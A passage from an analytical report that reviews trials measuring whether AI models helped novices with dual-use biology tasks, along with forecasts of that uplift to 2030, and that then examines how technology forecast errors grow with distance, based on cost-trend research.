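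The forecasters may have relied too much on written tests. Someone who knew that o3 had outscored most virologists on such a test might well have expected similar success in the laboratory.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If a future trial found a much larger effect, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

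### Larger gains at a computer

AI of the same generation helped novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which participants in Active Site's trial could also use.

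AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. People usually quote a figure of about four, which is the odds ratio (4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87). In Active Site's trial, the odds ratio was about 1.8 for growing cells, the core task where AI helped most clearly.

On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three benchmarks with expert scores. But AI did not help on one long virology problem. The novices had already received the paper with the key information for that problem, which suggests that AI often helps by finding such information.

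Only ten participants, all without a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 worked on longer programming problems. Some participants had experience testing AI or writing prompts, which could have made them better than average at getting help from it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for planning. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group that used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard practical tasks with AI, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for these studies. Persistence may also explain the link between use and success, since people who keep working at a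 task may ask more questions. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also suggested that AI can help with practical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task involving harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four.

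After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the group without AI, but its description of the attempts adds up to two. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so even the success rates without AI don't measure what novices can do by themselves.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much and the samples will always be small. They recommend recording in detail how people use AI and where they fail, which is a good way to find out why AI helps or doesn't. But forecasters also need a success rate that later trials can measure again, and ten people are too few to establish one.

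### Why the help didn't carry over

The difficulty of learning hands-on laboratory skills from text is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that a written answer can only describe. However, the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires hands-on skill, and more than half of the people without AI managed it.

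Bad advice was another large part of the problem. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with planning decisions that require only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have requested the right materials, but only 12 people finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

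The notebooks show, however, that many participants had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people, rather than 56, had a plan that could have worked. Since 12 of them finished, the success rate among people with a sound plan was 41%, not 21%. The practical part of the task was therefore easier than it had seemed and the planning was harder, even though a language model should be most useful for planning.

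An expert might have noticed these errors before acting on them, but novices often couldn't, because recognizing a wrong answer requires some of the knowledge they were asking for. Novices may also have trusted the models' correct answers too little. In the computer-based study, the AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%.

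Novices may also ask poor questions. Benchmark questions come from experts, who use the correct technical terms and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts matter, or may not think to show the model a picture. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on badly written questions than 2026 models do, and made several serious mistakes that the newer models avoid.

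In the laboratory, mistakes also take longer to discover. A programmer can test an AI's suggestion and see within seconds that it doesn't work, whereas biologists often have to wait overnight or several days for a result. Novices can make only a limited number of attempts in eight weeks, so each piece of wrong advice sets them back further. Participants seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The programmers in METR's first trial, by contrast, still believed after months of use that AI was making them faster.

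### AI in professional hands

Trained scientists can avoid several of these problems, because they know how to run an experiment and can tell when a suggestion makes no sense. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had improved the efficiency of a standard DNA-cloning procedure 79-fold. The model proposed changes, scientists tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. The result shows that AI's ideas can work in practice, but it covers only one procedure with an easily measured outcome, and the scientists did all the lab work.

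OpenAI published another example in November 2026, in which its general-purpose GPT-6 models designed new proteins. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests provided evidence that designs based on GPT-6.2's work attached to each of five targets. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News.

A success rate of 11% can be very useful to a professional laboratory, which can test many designs at once and discard the failures. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one that works. The novices in Active Site's trial, however, could lose weeks to one wrong choice early in a task.

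Professional researchers use AI a great deal, but it helps them less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall covers in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Deciding what to do next seems to be one of AI agents' weak points. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

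That benchmark comes from Gamow Labs, a startup that works on this problem. A laboratory's actual decision also isn't always the best one, but the benchmark still measures something that question tests leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments, on the grounds that tests built from published images may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Both benchmarks are too new to show a trend, and neither includes physical work.

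### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030

The 65 forecasters who answered the second survey also predicted what would happen if researchers repeated Active Site's trial. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Before learning the 2025 result, the full group had given a median forecast of 27% for that year, more than double the new forecast for 2030.

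These forecasts assume the same design, tasks and number of participants, but newer AI models, so they don't cover everything that AI might enable a novice to do by 2030. A novice outside the trial might have more than eight weeks, or use tools that didn't exist in 2025, such as glasses that display instructions during the work or systems that automate parts of it. For similar reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against using even the 2025 result as a worst-case estimate.

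Few novices in the 2025 trial completed these tasks in eight weeks, with or without AI, which is a sound reason to start from a low figure. But one trial can't show how fast the figure will rise, because a single result fits an S-curve of any steepness, so the rise from 5.2% to 11% rests on judgement rather than extrapolation.

The forecast is also cautious. It implies a gain of 0.16 a year on the logit scale, while scores on SWE-bench Verified gained at least 0.51 in 2025. At that pace, the completion rate would reach about 41% in 2030. There is no particular reason to expect laboratory work to improve at the same pace as software work, but the comparison shows how much the forecast depends on an assumed rate of progress that nobody has measured.

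The forecasters agreed with each other more closely than the evidence justifies. Half of their forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, the only result in that range is exactly five people completing the tasks, which would happen less than one time in five even if the true rate were 6.5%. The range shows how similar the forecasts became after the forecasters had seen the same result and each other's estimates, and it shouldn't be read as a prediction interval for the next trial.

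A second trial of the same size could easily miss the predicted rise from 5.2% to 11%, which is a difference of four or five people. The first trial had 77 people with AI, and researchers would need about 270 in each trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

Such trials are also slow to organize. A researcher who worked on Active Site's trial wrote for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The researcher considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since one leading biology benchmark cost more than the trial. He or she proposes running about two trials a year to check whether benchmark results carry over to real laboratories. At that rate, forecasters could have a usable trend before 2030 if the tasks stayed the same. The existing studies can't be combined into a trend because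 the Los Alamos pilot used a different task, an older model and expert help.

Until then, the most useful evidence may come from parts of the trial. In 2025, 60 people in the AI group requested materials for the DNA task, and 12 completed it. Among those who had a sound plan, 41% finished. If newer models had given all 60 a sound plan and the same share had finished, about 25 people would have completed the task. If a third of those had also completed the other two core tasks, as four of the 12 did, the overall rate would have been about 11%.

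Forecasters expect this level in 2030. To reach it, models would only need to avoid planning errors that, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, they had already stopped making in 2026. The calculation is probably too optimistic, because the people who made sound plans in 2025 may also have been better at practical work. Repeating the trial with newer models could test it. The success rate on the DNA task should rise well above 16% if bad advice was the main obstacle, but barely change if the obstacle was hands-on skill.

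## How forecast errors grow with distance in other technologies

The forecast that 11% of novices with AI would complete the wet-lab trial's core tasks in 2030 extends about four years ahead. Most AI forecasts that can be scored extended only one or two. Researchers have used the much longer records of older technologies to measure how much forecast errors grow with each extra year. With six years of data, a four-year forecast typically misses by about 2.4 times as much as a one-year forecast.

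### Forecasting from past dates

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each past year, they forecast all the later costs using only the previous six years of data. This method, called hindcasting, gave them 8,212 forecasts to compare with the real costs.

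Their forecasting rule takes the latest cost and assumes that it will keep changing at its recent average rate. The model behind the rule treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a steady trend plus random shocks:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the trend, and K is the typical size of a shock (its standard deviation). Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, the model's forecast for every later year is also 10% higher. The more common approach fits a straight line through all the points and treats one year's shock as having no effect on the next year's cost. Farmer and Lafond found that their model's forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short distances.

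### Why the error grows

For a forecast t years ahead, the model's average squared error is

K² × (t + t²/m),

where m is the number of yearly changes in the data. Six years of data contain five changes, so m = 5.

The first term, t, comes from future shocks. There are t of them, and because they are independent, their variances add up. The second term comes from having to estimate the trend from m past changes, an estimate with a variance of K²/m. The same error in the trend is added to the forecast every year, so after t years the accumulated error is t times as large and its square is t² times as large.

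| Years ahead | Future shocks (t) | Misjudged trend (t²/5) | Total | Typical error, compared with one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |

The typical error is the square root of the total, so the four-year error is √(7.2 / 1.2), or about 2.4, times the one-year error. If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, it would be 2.0 times.

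The estimated trend is also fragile, even though it averages five yearly changes. The values in the middle cancel when the changes are added, so the average depends only on the first and last years. One unusual year at either end changes the slope of the whole forecast, as the choice of whether to count o3 as a 2024 model did in the SWE-bench Verified example.

Actual forecast errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that partly carry over into the following year. With the carry-over that best fits their data, the error of a four-year forecast is about 3.1 times that of a one-year forecast.

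### Fast technologies are harder to forecast

How much these multiples matter depends on K, which varies widely between technologies. The next table shows the errors that the simple formula gives, with six years of data, for Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K. An error of 1.5 times means that the cost forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Typical one-year error | Typical four-year error |
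|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polystyrene | 6% | 0.09 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 2.5 times | 9.3 times |

Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, though they suggested that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. If the pattern extends to AI, forecasts of METR's time horizons should have very large errors, because even at the slow doubling time of seven months, the horizons have grown faster than any technology in the sample improved.

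A long record narrows the forecast range, but the range can still be wide. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes to forecast the price of solar panels from 2013 to 2030. Their model's central estimate for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, down from $0.82 in 2013, with a 95% range of about $0.02 to $1.18. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### More complicated methods

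*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A simple exponential trend over time was almost as accurate, because production usually grew exponentially and the two formulas therefore made nearly the same forecasts.

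Errors grew with distance under every formula. For solar electricity, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

One formula that combined time with production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas. For AI, this suggests that knowing how erratic a particular benchmark or trend is would help a forecaster more than choosing the best curve.

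Agreement between two forecasting methods is also weak evidence that they are accurate. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from Wright's law and from the exponential trend usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would have cancelled little of the error.

Adding data can make forecasts less accurate. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested predictions of whether a technology's record performance would advance in a given year, from 2005 to 2023. One model used four facts about the record's history, and another added 20 indicators describing the products on the market. The larger model was less accurate in most years, and when it predicted a high probability of an advance, advances happened less often than predicted.

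### Trend lines against expert judgement

Energy costs provide one of the few direct comparisons between trend methods and experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues checked forecasts of 2019 costs, made at most ten years earlier, against the actual costs. CMCC, a research centre involved in the work, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies.

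Both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think the cause was probably a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and market forces. The five errors are therefore not independent, and they caution against concluding that models generally forecast better than experts. The experts' narrow ranges are still a reason for caution, because experts also gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030.

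Experts have also erred in the other direction. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a broader study, seems to favour trends even more strongly, but its trend and expert forecasts covered very different questions. It checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to space technology. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert judgement. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, while half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on population, which changes slowly.

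Mullins also found no loss of accuracy with distance. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead and 36% for those more than 20 years ahead. But the test allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, which is three years for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a 30-year one. A similar success rate within a wider window means that the errors grew, which is consistent with Farmer and Lafond. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), did find that distance affected accuracy.

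Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study but learned little from it. The foundation's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that old forecasts are often too vague to score, rarely state probabilities, and have no simple baseline to compare them with. For example, one of the 1964 forecasts was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess computer fits that description.

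### Applying the formula to AI

Because benchmark scores have a ceiling, the formula makes more sense for logits than for raw scores. AI Digest's respondents forecast the year-end scores for 2025 with a root-mean-square error of about 0.65 logits across the four benchmarks scored in percentages. If such errors grow as cost errors do in the simple formula, a four-year forecast would typically miss by 1.6 logits. The table shows the forecast, and the scores one typical error above and below it, for a benchmark whose logit is expected to rise by 1 a year.

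| Score today | Range after one year | Range after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% to 84% | 92% to 99.6% |
| 5% | 7% to 22% | 37% to 93% |

The range of scores shrinks near the ceiling for the benchmark that starts at 50%, but at this pace an error of 1.6 logits still moves the date by about 19 months. The forecast for the benchmark that starts at 5% is almost useless four years out.

Only the 2021 contest offers a direct check over four years. Its forecast for the MATH benchmark was too low by 1.9 logits after one year and by at least 2.9 after four, so the error grew to at least 1.5 times its first-year size. One benchmark can't confirm or refute a multiple of 2.4, particularly when the first year contained a jump as large as Minerva's. But the forecast stayed too low after that jump, as it would after a permanent shock.

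Epoch AI's prediction intervals for benchmarks assume a fixed S-curve and don't allow for such shocks. If shocks to AI progress last, as shocks to the costs of older technologies did, those intervals are too narrow, and become more so the further ahead they extend.

AI tests also rarely last long enough for anyone to measure their shocks. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data with no gaps and no change in the unit of measurement. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. When Costa tried to forecast AI milestones, he found that new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the old scale and that testing procedures changed. Older technologies had a milder form of this problem, since a 1970 television was not the same product as a 1950 one.

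*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins several tests into one scale, which produces a longer record, but the unit may still change as the tests get harder. Fithian points out that we have no prior reason to expect new, longer tasks to follow the roughly linear relationship between human time and difficulty that holds for the current ones. Computing power is more comparable to the older cost records, because an arithmetic operation is the same unit now as in 2010.

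AI companies release new models every few months, which helps forecasters measure the shocks but barely improves their estimate of the trend when the record is short. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the estimated trend depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them, so 30 models released over two years give no better an estimate than three released over the same period. Forecasters could instead pool errors from many past benchmarks to set the range for a new one, as Farmer and Lafond did with 53 technologies.

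How far back the data should go is less clear. Farmer and Lafond's errors kept falling as they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests the trends were fairly stable. In AI, the longer record has given worse forecasts so far. METR's recent trend predicted the time horizons of November 2026 much better than its trend since 2019 did. If the trend has changed, ignoring the older data does little harm. Even if the trend is stable, cutting the record from six yearly changes to three would raise the typical four-year error by only 18%.

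The historical errors probably also understate the risk that progress will stop. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They chose these using the full price records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The data also omit technologies that disappeared before anyone had collected ten years of prices. The 53 remaining technologies include some with sharp changes of trend, which count towards the measured errors, but all 53 were cheaper at the end of their records than at the start.
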